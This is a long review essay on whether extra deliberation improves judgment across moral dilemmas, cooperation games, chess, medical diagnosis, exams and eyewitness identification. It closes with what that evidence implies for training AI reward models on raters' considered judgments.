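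In an influential study, *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton, Lyle Ungar and Greene had some participants take the Cognitive Reflection Test before judging moral dilemmas, expecting its trick questions to put them in a reflective mood. These participants gave more utilitarian answers than the control group, and people who scored higher on the test also gave more utilitarian answers. But the main experiment had only 92 participants, and its follow-up had 72. A project led by Florian Cova later repeated the experiment with 298 people, and Greene now cites that project among the evidence that utilitarian answers are not slower than deontological ones.

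### Response times, deadlines and instructions

Part of Greene's early evidence was that people took longer to give utilitarian answers. However, people tend to be slow to give any answer that is unusual for them. Someone who rarely approves of sacrificing one person to save five will probably hesitate when she does.

A 2017 meta-analysis of 26 data sets dealt with this problem by estimating how long people would take to give each answer to a dilemma where they were equally likely to give either. If utilitarian answers come from correcting an intuition, they should still take longer. The estimated difference was almost zero, and the margin of error rules out a difference of more than about 4%. People who often gave utilitarian answers did take longer in general. So reflective people may be more likely to hold utilitarian views, even if they don't reach each verdict by overriding an intuition.

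Other experimenters tracked the computer mouse while people chose their answers. If deliberation overrides a deontological intuition, the pointer should often start toward the deontological answer and then turn toward the other one. But it switched in that direction about as often as in the opposite direction.

Experiments that manipulate deliberation give Greene's prediction little more support. A later meta-analysis combined 68 studies, with 14,003 participants, that used deadlines, memory loads, tiring tasks or instructions to reflect. More deliberation made people more utilitarian by 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12), roughly the difference between 50% and 52% of people approving of the sacrifice. The effect was no larger in cases like Footbridge, where the theory most clearly predicts an effect. Small studies with results against the theory also seemed to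 be missing, and a standard correction for this reduced the estimate to −0.02. The effect was slightly larger (0.11) in studies with a successful manipulation check, but nearly half the results came from studies without any check.

Counting utilitarian answers is also a crude measure, because someone who approves of pushing may want to save lives or may simply not mind hurting people. A technique called process dissociation separates the two by adding dilemmas in which the harmful act would do more damage than it prevents. Suppose someone rejects the harmful act in a share *c* of these added dilemmas and a share *i* of the ordinary ones. Her utilitarian and deontological tendencies are then

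*U* = *c* − *i* and *D* = *i*/(1 − *U*).

A person who rejects 90% of the harmful acts in the added dilemmas and 50% in the ordinary ones has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. Someone who approves of every harmful act has a *U* of zero, even though she would look perfectly utilitarian on a simple count of approvals. If Greene is right, deliberation should raise *U*. The estimated increase in 12 studies with 2,577 participants was 0.11 standard deviations, but the interval ran from −0.01 to 0.23, which includes zero.

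Some results are evidence against Greene. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research in which people who thought about their reasons became more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) found no link between intelligence and utilitarian judgment in three studies with 675 people (*r* = −0.02). This is weaker evidence, because comparing five lives with one does not require high intelligence.

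### First and final moral verdicts

Bago and De Neys applied the two-response paradigm to moral dilemmas in four studies, reported in *The intuitive greater good* (2019). In over 70% of the cases where people's final verdict was utilitarian, their first verdict had been utilitarian too. This is close to the 75% for base-rate problems, and both figures may partly reflect how little people reconsidered.

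People who give deontological answers also seem to notice the utilitarian argument. Researchers compare their reactions to ordinary dilemmas with their reactions to reversed ones, such as whether to kill five people to save one, in which consequences and moral rules favor the same answer. According to De Neys, people tend to be slower and less confident on the ordinary dilemmas. He concludes that utilitarian and deontological answers can both be intuitive.

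Greene largely accepts this in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), but he still thinks the two kinds of judgment come from different processes. His main evidence is from patients with brain damage. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who have weaker emotional responses, are much more likely to give utilitarian answers. Damage to the hippocampus has been linked to giving more deontological answers. Greene argues that utilitarian judgments are more recognisably rational because they rest on an explicit understanding of costs and benefits, even when they come to mind quickly.

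If Greene's revised theory is right, we can't tell whether someone has deliberated from whether her verdict is utilitarian or deontological. The brain studies don't establish which verdict is better. A utilitarian could say that the patients are free of a misleading emotion, and a critic could say that they have lost the ability to feel why pushing someone off a bridge is wrong.

### Moral dumbfounding

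Psychologists have also studied whether people keep a moral judgment after their reasons for it are rebutted. In the best-known example, from work by Haidt and his colleagues, an adult brother and sister, Mark and Julie, have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say this was wrong. When they mention the risk of birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminds them that the story rules these out. Some people eventually admit they can't explain their judgment but keep it anyway, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

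People who keep a moral verdict after giving up their reasons for it probably didn't base it on those reasons. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, describe such failures to justify a verdict as a central motivation for doubting that moral judgment comes from conscious reasoning. But people can explain some of their moral judgments. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) found that participants often cited the principle that harming someone is worse than letting harm happen. They seldom cited the principle that harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than harming them as a side effect, even though they followed it in their verdicts.

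Edward Royzman and his colleagues objected in 2015 that many people don't believe sex between the siblings in the story could be harmless, even when an interviewer assures them it was. A person can also accept that nothing bad happened and still condemn the siblings for taking the risk, just as she might condemn a drunk driver who got home safely. When Royzman's team took account of such beliefs, very few participants seemed to lack reasons for their judgment.

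Cillian McHugh and his colleagues replied in 2020 that agreeing with a reason when a researcher offers it doesn't show that the reason produced the verdict. The researchers counted people as having a reason only if those people also came up with it themselves, and in two of the three studies they checked whether people applied it consistently to other cases. Dumbfounding reappeared under this stricter test. The test may be too strict, though, since people are often inconsistent about reasons that do influence them. Dumbfounding probably happens, but the story of Mark and Julie makes it look more common than it is.

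Paxton, Ungar and Greene used the same story to test whether reasoning can change a moral judgment. They gave participants either a strong or a weak argument defending the siblings. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, which weren't a concern here because the siblings used contraception. It persuaded people more than the weak argument did, but only if they had extra time to think before answering. Time seems to have helped because people had a good argument to think about. That fits the evidence from statistical problems, where teaching people a rule worked much better than telling them to reflect. But this was only one experiment, and a change of mind about the siblings isn't necessarily an improvement.

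### Whether people cooperate by intuition

Like moral judgments, choices to cooperate are hard to score, even though they involve real money. If each unit contributed in a public goods game pays all four players half a unit, contributing one unit leaves the contributor half a unit poorer and the group one unit richer. If deliberation leads someone to keep her money, it has improved her decision by the standard of self-interest but worsened it by the standard of the group's total payoff.

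David Rand argues that deliberation makes people more selfish in anonymous, one-off cooperation games. According to his social heuristics hypothesis, people usually benefit from cooperating in daily life, because they meet the same people again and have reputations to protect. They develop a habit of cooperating and carry it into the laboratory. If they stop to think, they realise that nobody in the game can reward or punish them.

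His 2012 study with Greene and Nowak seemed to support this, but the 2017 *Registered replication report* concluded that its own results were consistent with selection bias and no causal effect.

Rand had meanwhile combined the results of many experiments that used different methods. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, a news item from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that intuition increased cooperation only in games where selfishness always earned the most. This matches his hypothesis, which predicts that deliberation reduces cooperation only when cooperating doesn't pay.

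Rand (2019), in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, then analysed 91 experiments and included people who had not followed the instructions. The overall increase in cooperation was 3.1 percentage points, but much of it came from experiments in which people were told to rely on emotion rather than reason. Without those experiments, the increase was 1.6 points (p = 0.009), or an extra 0.6 of a unit for a player with 40 units to give.

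A separate meta-analysis, published in 2020, covered 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found an effect of 2.2 points. After the researchers removed six experiments that used appeals to emotion, the effect fell to 1.0 point and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.076). In preregistered studies alone, it was 0.8 points. Rand and these researchers disagree about whether the remaining effect is real, but their estimates are close. If the effect is one point, a single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

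The effects of telling players to rely on emotion are hard to interpret. A player told to follow her heart may infer that the experimenter wants her to be generous, or the instruction may make her think about kindness. In either case, her generosity is a response to the instruction and provides little evidence of what she does by intuition.

Another meta-analysis found no overall effect of intuition on altruism, including in games where one person decides how much to give another. In his review *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, Capraro (2019, last revised 2023) proposes that intuition favours self-preservation, leading people to avoid being harmed, to avoid harming others (especially if they might suffer for it themselves) and to dislike getting less than others. Intuition could therefore make people less willing to harm others without making them more generous. There is little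 evidence that a few minutes of thought make people noticeably more or less cooperative.

### Philosophers who reflect

Many philosophers give special weight to considered judgments. John Rawls, for example, thought that people should start with judgments they had made calmly and without a personal stake, then adjust their moral principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. Similarly, some philosophers dismiss surveys of the public because they think a quick answer to a questionnaire is weak evidence of what someone would think after careful reflection.

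Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this defence without needing to know the right answers, by varying the order in which people read moral cases. Whether it is right to divert a trolley shouldn't depend on whether someone has just read the footbridge case, so people whose verdicts change with the order are responding to something irrelevant. In their 2012 study, order influenced professional philosophers about as much as it influenced other people.

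Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked about general principles after everyone had read all the cases, and the order of the cases still affected which principles the philosophers endorsed. Some of them had perhaps adopted principles to fit the verdicts they had just given, as Haidt's theory would predict. The effect on verdicts could also come from learning, since someone who has just condemned pushing a man off a bridge may notice a similarity to Switch that she would otherwise have missed. Learning is a weaker explanation for the effect on principles, because by then all the philosophers had seen the same material.

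In 2015 the same researchers tested whether reflection would help. They told some participants to take their time, enforced a short delay, and encouraged them to consider different versions of each case and different ways of describing it. These participants took longer, but the order of the cases influenced them as much as it influenced the others. Wording also influenced them just as much in a version of the disease problem that Rubinstein's students answered. Philosophers who said they had expertise on the issues, or had held a stable opinion before the study, were no less affected.

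This is stronger evidence than a simple failure to change people's minds, because their judgments had a known flaw and reflection didn't correct it. The instruction also resembled the advice to consider the opposite, which had worked in some other experiments. However, the study covered only a few kinds of case, and trolley problems may be unusually sensitive to order because the considerations on each side are so evenly matched.

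### Reflection on thought experiments

Markus Kneer and colleagues tested the defence more broadly in *On second thought*, with five studies and more than 1,800 participants. They used philosophical thought experiments, including puzzles about whether a person knows something or is only right by luck. They encouraged some participants to reflect, using methods such as delays, payment and requests for reasons. These participants gave much the same verdicts as those who answered in the usual way.

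The result suggests that careless answers aren't the only problem with surveys. But the methods may have been too weak to prompt much reflection, since similar ones improved scores by less than 0.2 standard deviations in Isler and Yilmaz's experiment. If Kneer's five studies were equal in size and each compared two groups, a single study would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect that small.

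Defenders of considered judgment can also say that they mean more than a minute or two of extra thought. Antti Kauppinen argued in 2007 that philosophers learn what people really think about a case by discussing it with them, because a conversation can uncover misunderstandings and bring up comparisons. A philosopher may work on one problem for years, read objections to her view and abandon principles that have unacceptable consequences. None of these experiments reproduced that process, so they can't show that it fails.

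If the reply is right, the experiments also provide no evidence that sustained reflection works. Its defenders would need to say what it should achieve, such as verdicts that no longer depend on the order of the cases, and then test whether it does. The closest existing test is Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study of experts, many of whom had presumably thought about trolley cases long before taking part. Order still affected their verdicts, although people filling in a questionnaire may not draw on all their earlier thinking.

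## Extra time in expert work, examinations and eyewitness decisions

In chess, medical diagnosis, examinations and eyewitness identification, researchers can compare a judgment with a right answer, or with something close to one, which they can't do for moral dilemmas such as the trolley problem. Extra time helps in some of these tasks and does little in others. Some studies also seem to disagree only because one assigned people their thinking time and another let them choose it.

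### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman studied the errors of intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied the skilled hunches of firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), the two worked out where they agreed. They treat skilled intuition as a kind of recognition. A fire commander senses that a building is about to collapse because something about the fire resembles earlier ones, even if he can't say what.

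Such recognition is reliable only if the environment is regular, meaning that signs the expert can observe consistently predict what happens later. The expert also needs a lot of practice with quick, clear feedback to learn the signs. Kahneman and Klein would therefore trust a nurse's feeling that an infant is falling ill more than a trader's hunch about a share. If a public sign predicted the share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. People can also be experts at only part of their job. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but bad at spotting fraud, and feel equally confident about both.

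Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often suspected that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

These conditions show when intuition is good, but not when deliberation is better. Thinking for an hour about an unpredictable share price may be no more useful than a hunch. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, compares the two directly. A shopper can estimate her bill from how full her trolley looks, or she can add up the prices. Her estimate will be rough but seldom wildly wrong, while adding gives the exact total unless she misplaces a decimal point, which can make it ten times too high.

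Intuition, which Hogarth calls "tacit" thought, is therefore risky when it is biased, and analysis is risky when a task is so complex that people don't know the right rule or misapply it. The table shows which method Hogarth expects to be more accurate.

| Bias in intuition | Easy to analyse | Moderately hard to analyse | Very hard to analyse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Deliberation | Deliberation | Unclear |
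| Medium | Deliberation | Little difference | Intuition |
| Small or none | No difference | Intuition | Intuition |

Hogarth acknowledges that nobody had tested the scheme as a whole, but some experiments fit it. He cites a 2000 study by John McMackin and Paul Slovic, in which giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement and better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon.

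Ayal, Rusou and colleagues (2015), in *Determinants of judgment and decision making quality*, told some students that research had shown logic to produce the best decisions, and told others the same about intuition. Among 81 students who answered six questions designed to reveal biases, those told to use logic gave biased answers 47% of the time, compared with 58% of those told to use intuition. The experiment had no group without instructions, so the difference may have arisen because the appeal to intuition did harm rather than because the appeal to logic helped, as in Lawson and colleagues' experiment. In a second experiment, the appeal to logic helped with multiplication and the appeal to intuition helped with judging faces. But the researchers scored both tasks by whether people's choices were consistent, and consistent judgments of faces can still be wrong.

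### Chess

Chess meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions unusually well because the rules never change and players quickly find out when they have blundered. Chess programs also now play so much better than any human that researchers can use them to grade every move.

Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (*The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, 2012) gave chess players up to five minutes to think about a position and compared the first move they mentioned with the one they finally chose. Stronger players started with better moves, but players at every level tended to end with a better move than their first, at least in complex positions. Differences in difficulty can't explain the gain, because each player's two moves came from the same position. However, the comparison could miss some of the benefit of thinking, because players may have already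 thought about the position before mentioning their first move.

Very strong players may gain less from extra time. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), players gave a quick choice, then other candidate moves, and then their final choice. Near-experts chose better moves when they had more time, but masters did not. Weaker players had particular trouble with tactics, which require calculating a short sequence of moves, and haste made this worse.

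In professional chess tournaments, by contrast, players seem to choose worse moves when they think for longer. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 games between players of about grandmaster strength. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often know by heart, and counted a move as good if it matched the first choice of the chess program Stockfish. Each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a drop of 2.3 percentage points in the chance of a match. The drop was still 1.6 points after the researchers adjusted for the time left on the clock, the complexity of the position and the gap in value between the best two moves. They reached the same conclusion in the published version, *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (2026), which according to Silicon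 Canals covers about 215,000 moves, including many from faster games.

In *Complex decisions* (2026), a press release from his university, LMU, Sunde says that when objective difficulty is constant, "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions". This accurately describes the data, but it doesn't show that players would decide better by hurrying, because they chose how long to think and presumably thought longest when they were unsure. The researchers' adjustments for difficulty can't fully remove this problem, because they are based on how hard a position is for a computer, and a move that Stockfish finds at once may look unnatural to a human.

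The formula for accumulating evidence, P(correct) = Φ(*v*√*T*/*s*), shows how slow moves can be less accurate than fast ones even if more thinking improves every move. Suppose a chess player is choosing between two moves. In a clear position, *v*/*s* is 1, and she decides after one minute with an 84% chance of being right. In an unclear position, *v*/*s* is only 0.2, and she decides after nine minutes with a 73% chance. Her slow move is more likely to be wrong, but if she had made it after one minute, her chance of being right would have been only 58%.

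The tournament data offer weak evidence of this benefit. When players spent equally long on moves in similar positions, those with more time left on the clock did slightly better, by about 0.6 percentage points for every extra ten minutes. Sunde and his co-authors suggest that these players may have been under less stress.

Players also seem to know roughly when thinking is worthwhile. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) used over 12 million online games to compare the moves a chess program selects after a very shallow search and after a deep one. Players thought longer in positions where the deep search found a much better move, and stronger players adjusted their time more than weaker ones did.

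A better comparison holds the position constant and varies the available time. In 2025, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues did this in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, using two positions that had each occurred more than 12,000 times. The games ranged from one minute per player to 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. In one position, the obvious move was also the best, and players with more time chose no better. In the other, a deep search found a move that raised the estimated chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Players in slower games chose better moves in that position, although the gain levelled off. Weaker players gained most. Players had picked the speed of their games, so those in slow games may have differed from those in fast ones. Two positions are also a small sample.

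Giving players more time doesn't guarantee better play, even in a game of calculation. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment with a simpler board game, four-in-a-row. Players given more time per move planned further ahead but did not play better, possibly because they also overlooked more.

### Medical diagnosis

Doctors' faster diagnoses also tend to be right more often, as Jonathan Sherbino and his colleagues found among residents (doctors in specialist training) in 2012. As with the chess result, this is because easy cases take less time. But medical researchers have also run experiments in which they decided who had to hurry.

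ALQahtani and colleagues (2016) gave 42 residents eight written cases and told some of the residents after each case that they were behind schedule. These residents averaged 96 seconds per case and scored an average of 0.33 for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, while the others averaged 152 seconds and scored 0.51. Hurrying therefore lowered accuracy substantially, though the reminders may also have caused stress, which could lower accuracy by itself.

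Telling doctors to slow down has been less useful. Norman and colleagues (2014) had 204 Canadian medical residents diagnose 20 cases. They told some to work as quickly as they could without making mistakes, and the rest to be careful, thorough and reflective. The reflective group took 89 seconds per case and the fast group 69, but they were right about equally often (45.0% and 44.5%). Norman's fast group was under much milder pressure than ALQahtani's. Lawson and colleagues' instruction to reflect also did little to improve answers to statistical problems.

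Simply taking a second look at a case doesn't improve diagnosis much either. When Sandra Monteiro and her colleagues (2015) let residents return to their cases, the residents revised only about 8% of their diagnoses, and average accuracy rose from about 60% to 61%. People in the two-response experiments also rarely changed their first answers.

Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt developed structured reflection, a procedure that gives doctors specific steps to follow in the extra time. A doctor writes down her first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those she would expect but doesn't see. She names alternative diagnoses, repeats the steps for each, and ranks them all. The procedure is a detailed form of considering the opposite. In a 2008 experiment by Mamede and her colleagues, structured reflection improved diagnoses of complex cases but made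 no difference to simple ones, where the first diagnosis was usually good.

In 2010, Mamede's team tested whether the procedure could also correct a known bias. They had 36 residents review several diagnoses and later diagnose new cases, some of which looked like the earlier ones but were different diseases. Second-year residents tended to give the familiar but wrong diagnosis, and their accuracy improved when they went through the structured steps. No group looked at the same cases again without the steps, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the structure and how much from the second look. Monteiro's results suggest that a second look alone would have improved accuracy only a little.

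Across many studies, the benefit is small. A 2022 meta-analysis by Justine Staal and her colleagues combined experiments on reasoning aids for clinicians, including checklists and guided reflection, and found an average improvement in accuracy of about 0.2 standard deviations. Most experiments of this kind use written cases that already contain the relevant findings. On a ward, a doctor can spend extra time examining the patient again or ordering a test, which might help far more than rethinking the same facts. (Distracting doctors with puzzles before they decide has shown no reliable benefit.)

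### Changing answers in examinations

Changing an answer on a multiple-choice test more often raises a student's score than lowers it, although students are often told to stick with their first answer. Justin Kruger, Derrick Wirtz and Dale Miller (2005) looked for eraser marks on the exam papers of 1,561 psychology students and found 3,291 changed answers. Of these, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong and 23% from one wrong answer to another. Ludy Benjamin and his colleagues had reviewed 33 earlier studies in 1984 and also found that changes usually help.

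The gain was modest, at about half a question per student (0.26 × 3,291/1,561 = 0.55). But the ratio of good changes to bad ones is impressive, because most first answers on a university exam are presumably right. If 75% of them were, and students had changed answers at random, about 75% of the changes would have started from a right answer, whereas only 25% did. A tendency to find first answers less compelling over time might explain part of the gain in the two-response experiments, but on its own it would have lowered these students' scores.

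The figures show that a student who has come to prefer another answer is usually right to switch. A later question may have reminded her of a fact, or she may have noticed that she misread the word "not". Because the students chose which answers to change, the figures don't mean that a student would gain by changing answers she feels sure of. Justin Couchman and his colleagues (2016) found that the confidence ratings students wrote down while answering were a useful guide to which answers were right. By the end of an exam, a student may no longer remember which answers were guesses.

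Kruger and his colleagues think the advice to stick with a first answer survives because people regret changing a right answer more than failing to change a wrong one. A student who erased a right answer feels that she threw away a mark and remembers it, but she soon forgets the wrong answers she left alone.

### Fast and slow eyewitnesses

In eyewitness identification, by contrast, faster decisions seem to be more accurate. In four studies by David Dunning and Scott Perretta (2002), witnesses who picked someone from a line-up within about 10 to 12 seconds were right nearly 90% of the time, while those who took longer were right only about half the time. Nathan Weber and his colleagues (2004) also found, with 3,213 participants, that accurate identifications were faster on average. However, the cut-off that best separated right from wrong choices ranged from 5 to 29 seconds between experiments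 and often didn't separate them well, so a court couldn't rely on any fixed number of seconds.

The witnesses in these studies chose their own pace. Someone with a strong memory of the culprit recognises him almost immediately, and witnesses who are right often say that the face just "popped out". When the memory is weak, a witness compares the faces with one another and may choose whoever looks most like the culprit, even if the culprit isn't there. A quick choice is therefore a sign of a good memory, but telling a hesitant witness to hurry wouldn't improve her memory.

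Neil Brewer and his colleagues (2012) tested the effect of a deadline. Witnesses saw one face at a time and had a few seconds to rate their confidence that it was the culprit. When the researchers used these ratings to classify each witness's decision, accuracy was 24% to 66% higher than with a traditional line-up that also showed one face at a time. The deadline may have kept witnesses from talking themselves into or out of a match. But the new procedure also replaced a single choice with a set of ratings, which carry more information, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the deadline.

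The evidence therefore gives little reason to think that studying a line-up for longer helps a witness, but it doesn't show that the extra time does harm. The clearest evidence of harm is for using the time to describe the face in words.

### What predicts a gain from time

Extra time seems most useful when people can check the steps in their reasoning. A chess player who plans to take a pawn can imagine her opponent's reply and see that she would lose her queen. A witness who thinks number four in a lineup looks familiar has no steps to check, so she can only look again and ask herself whether he still looks familiar.

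Checking also requires knowledge. A doctor can't list the findings missing from a case unless she knows what the disease normally causes, just as people who don't know the conjunction rule can't use it to correct their answer about Linda. Structured reflection may therefore do little for a student who has never learned about the disease.

For extra time to help, people also need something new to find. The exam taker may remember a fact she learned weeks ago, and the doctor may notice a test result she had skipped. In the chess position where the obvious move was the best, more time made no difference.

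Finally, the information has to remain available while people think. A chessboard, an exam paper and a written case stay in view, but a witness has to rely on a memory that fades, and the other faces in the line-up may blur it. Most people who chose between imaginary cars also had to rely on memory.

These features are an interpretation of four quite different tasks, and they tend to occur together, so it is hard to say which matters most. Experimenters could separate them by, for example, giving students ten extra minutes to review an exam and randomly varying whether the questions stay visible or whether students first reread a page of their textbook. If the features matter, the extra time should improve scores more when the questions are visible, and more still after the rereading.

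## What the evidence implies for training AI on considered judgments

AI developers use people's judgments as training data, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater reads two answers from a language model and picks the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. If raters consistently prefer a bad kind of answer, the language model will learn to give it. Some researchers therefore want to train AI on what people would judge after reflection.

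The reward model gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, if answer A scores *d* points more than answer B, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ).

This comes to 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A is one point ahead and 88% if it is two points ahead. The formula treats a rater's inconsistency as random noise around a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no such preference, especially on questions about values.

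### How long raters take

Rating times depend heavily on the material. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), five professional raters took about 45 seconds per comparison, after two hours of training and 100 practice examples. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to compare two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. Experts who compared paintings for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) took a median of 21 to 28 seconds per pair. The software made them wait at least 10 seconds, but this probably changed little because they usually took longer.

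Raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) said which of two answers they would rather receive. They weren't asked for reasons, though they could add a note. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If a rater picks her usual favourite with probability *p* each time, independently, her two verdicts will match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This equals 0.68 when *p* is 0.8, so a single verdict would differ from her usual preference about one time in five. The majority of three independent verdicts would match her usual preference 90% of the time. Asking again might therefore help as much as asking for more thought, although it would help less with pairs she finds almost equally good.

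### The argument for considered judgments

In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents, which would take whatever action a human overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) more modestly propose guiding people through reflection before learning from them. They argue that people often don't have ready-made preferences about unfamiliar situations, and that reflection "helps individuals transform their latent values into concrete preferences".

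The case for training on considered judgments seems to need four premises:

1. Deliberation makes verdicts more accurate.
2. It does so for the kinds of question that raters answer.
3. The reasons raters give are the ones that produced their verdicts.
4. Deliberation doesn't merely entrench a rater's first verdict.

A developer who uses only people's verdicts doesn't need the premise about reasons, but Blair and colleagues do, because their reward model takes people's explanations as input.

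Christiano's proposal also requires the AI to predict a verdict that nobody has given. Most experiments on deliberation lasted seconds or minutes, so they provide little evidence about what people would conclude after weeks of study. A developer who trains a model on seven-minute verdicts in the hope that it will predict the results of long reflection has no data to check its predictions against.

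### Which verdicts become more accurate

Deliberation most plausibly improves accuracy when raters look for mistakes in mathematics, code or factual claims, because the answers stay on the screen and raters can check them step by step. Even so, telling people to reflect did little in Lawson and colleagues' experiment, and knowing the relevant rule mattered more. A rater who doesn't know the programming language won't find a bug by reading the code for longer. Developers would probably gain more by choosing raters who know the subject and letting them run the code or look up the facts than by asking raters to deliberate for longer.

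The premise that longer deliberation improves judgment is weaker for tone, humour and other matters of taste. Wilson's experiments suggest that analysing one's reasons can make such preferences worse, though the experiments were small. A developer who wants to know which joke people find funnier has little reason to ask them to explain their choice at length.

Researchers can check whether people's judgments about harm and values are consistent, even though they can't measure their accuracy directly. Ghafouri and colleagues examined a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the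 same thing.

Deliberation might reduce such contradictions, especially if raters see both versions together. But the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study were just as sensitive to wording and order after reflecting, so a developer can't assume deliberation will help.

Selecting raters for consistency can change the verdict on a request. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and that dropping the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. This doesn't show that the consistent raters are right, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself.

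Some inconsistent ratings may not reflect any preference at all. In another dataset, the researchers found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as "non-attitudes", meaning the person probably had no real opinion. One rater scored an AI's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. More reflection can't uncover a preference that doesn't exist, though it may create one. In such cases, letting raters say they have no preference seems better than making them think harder.

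Reflection is more promising in other cases. One rater gave 87 and later 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Reflection could help her notice both interpretations, but she would still have to decide which matters more.

### Whether raters know their reasons

Choice blindness also occurs when people compare AI answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online workers to choose one answer from each of 20 pairs. After four of these choices, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their selection, and asked them to explain their choice. They objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

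Their explanations give a more mixed picture:

| Content of the explanation | Share of all swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9.0% |
| Matched the answer they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Matched the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly justified the wrong answer. More matched the original choice, so some people apparently remembered what they liked even though they didn't report the swap. Language models sorted the explanations before a manual check, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

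These results are more worrying for raters' explanations than for the verdicts used in RLHF, though Wu argues that they undermine the verdicts. In ordinary rating work, nobody swaps the answers, and the software records the choice before a swap could affect it. The vague explanations are also a practical problem, because a reward model can't learn much from "Good response" even if the rater meant it.

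Deliberation may improve people's explanations. In a poster on three studies with 300 participants in total, Beauvais (2024) reports that in two of three kinds of task, people who solved a problem with time to deliberate were more likely to give a sound justification than people who solved it under time pressure. This supports Bago and De Neys's suggestion that people need deliberation to explain a correct intuition. But a sound justification may not describe how someone reached the answer, since they could have guessed correctly and worked out why afterwards.

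Asking raters to mark specific passages could make their reasons more useful. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, raters took 455 seconds to choose between answers and mark the parts of each they liked or disliked, only 9% longer than they took just to choose. Written explanations added far more time in Isler and Yilmaz's experiment. Marking at least shows the developer which words a rater objected to, although the rater may still be wrong about why she preferred the other answer.

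### When raters should explain themselves

The evidence on political headlines suggests that deliberation doesn't usually entrench people's views. But comparing long answers about immigration or gun control is harder than judging a headline, and raters may stop checking once they find a flaw in the answer they dislike.

Timing probably matters, since a late warning about having to justify a verdict didn't help people in Tetlock's simulated trial. A rater who chooses an answer and then explains the choice is in a similar position. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose. That seems sensible for factual accuracy or safety, where a developer can say in advance what counts. But for matters of taste, stating criteria first could make raters judge by whatever is easiest to put into words.

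Another possibility is to show each rater an argument for the answer she rejected, written by someone who preferred it, because people tend to evaluate other people's arguments better than their own. This should work best when one answer contains an error that raters will recognise once somebody points it out.

### A test of guided reflection

Blair and colleagues tested guided reflection with 30 participants. Twenty-one judged whether a simulated agent that collected apples among other agents' orchards behaved "respectfully", and the other nine judged what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone.

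Each participant first explained her verdicts on a varied set of examples. A language model then guessed which features she was using and suggested others, and she said whether these mattered to her. For example, a participant who had thought only about whether the agent took someone else's apples might also consider whether it left apples for others. She then answered questions about the cases that were hardest for the system to predict. Finally, she labelled 50 new scenarios, and the researchers tested how well the system predicted her labels.

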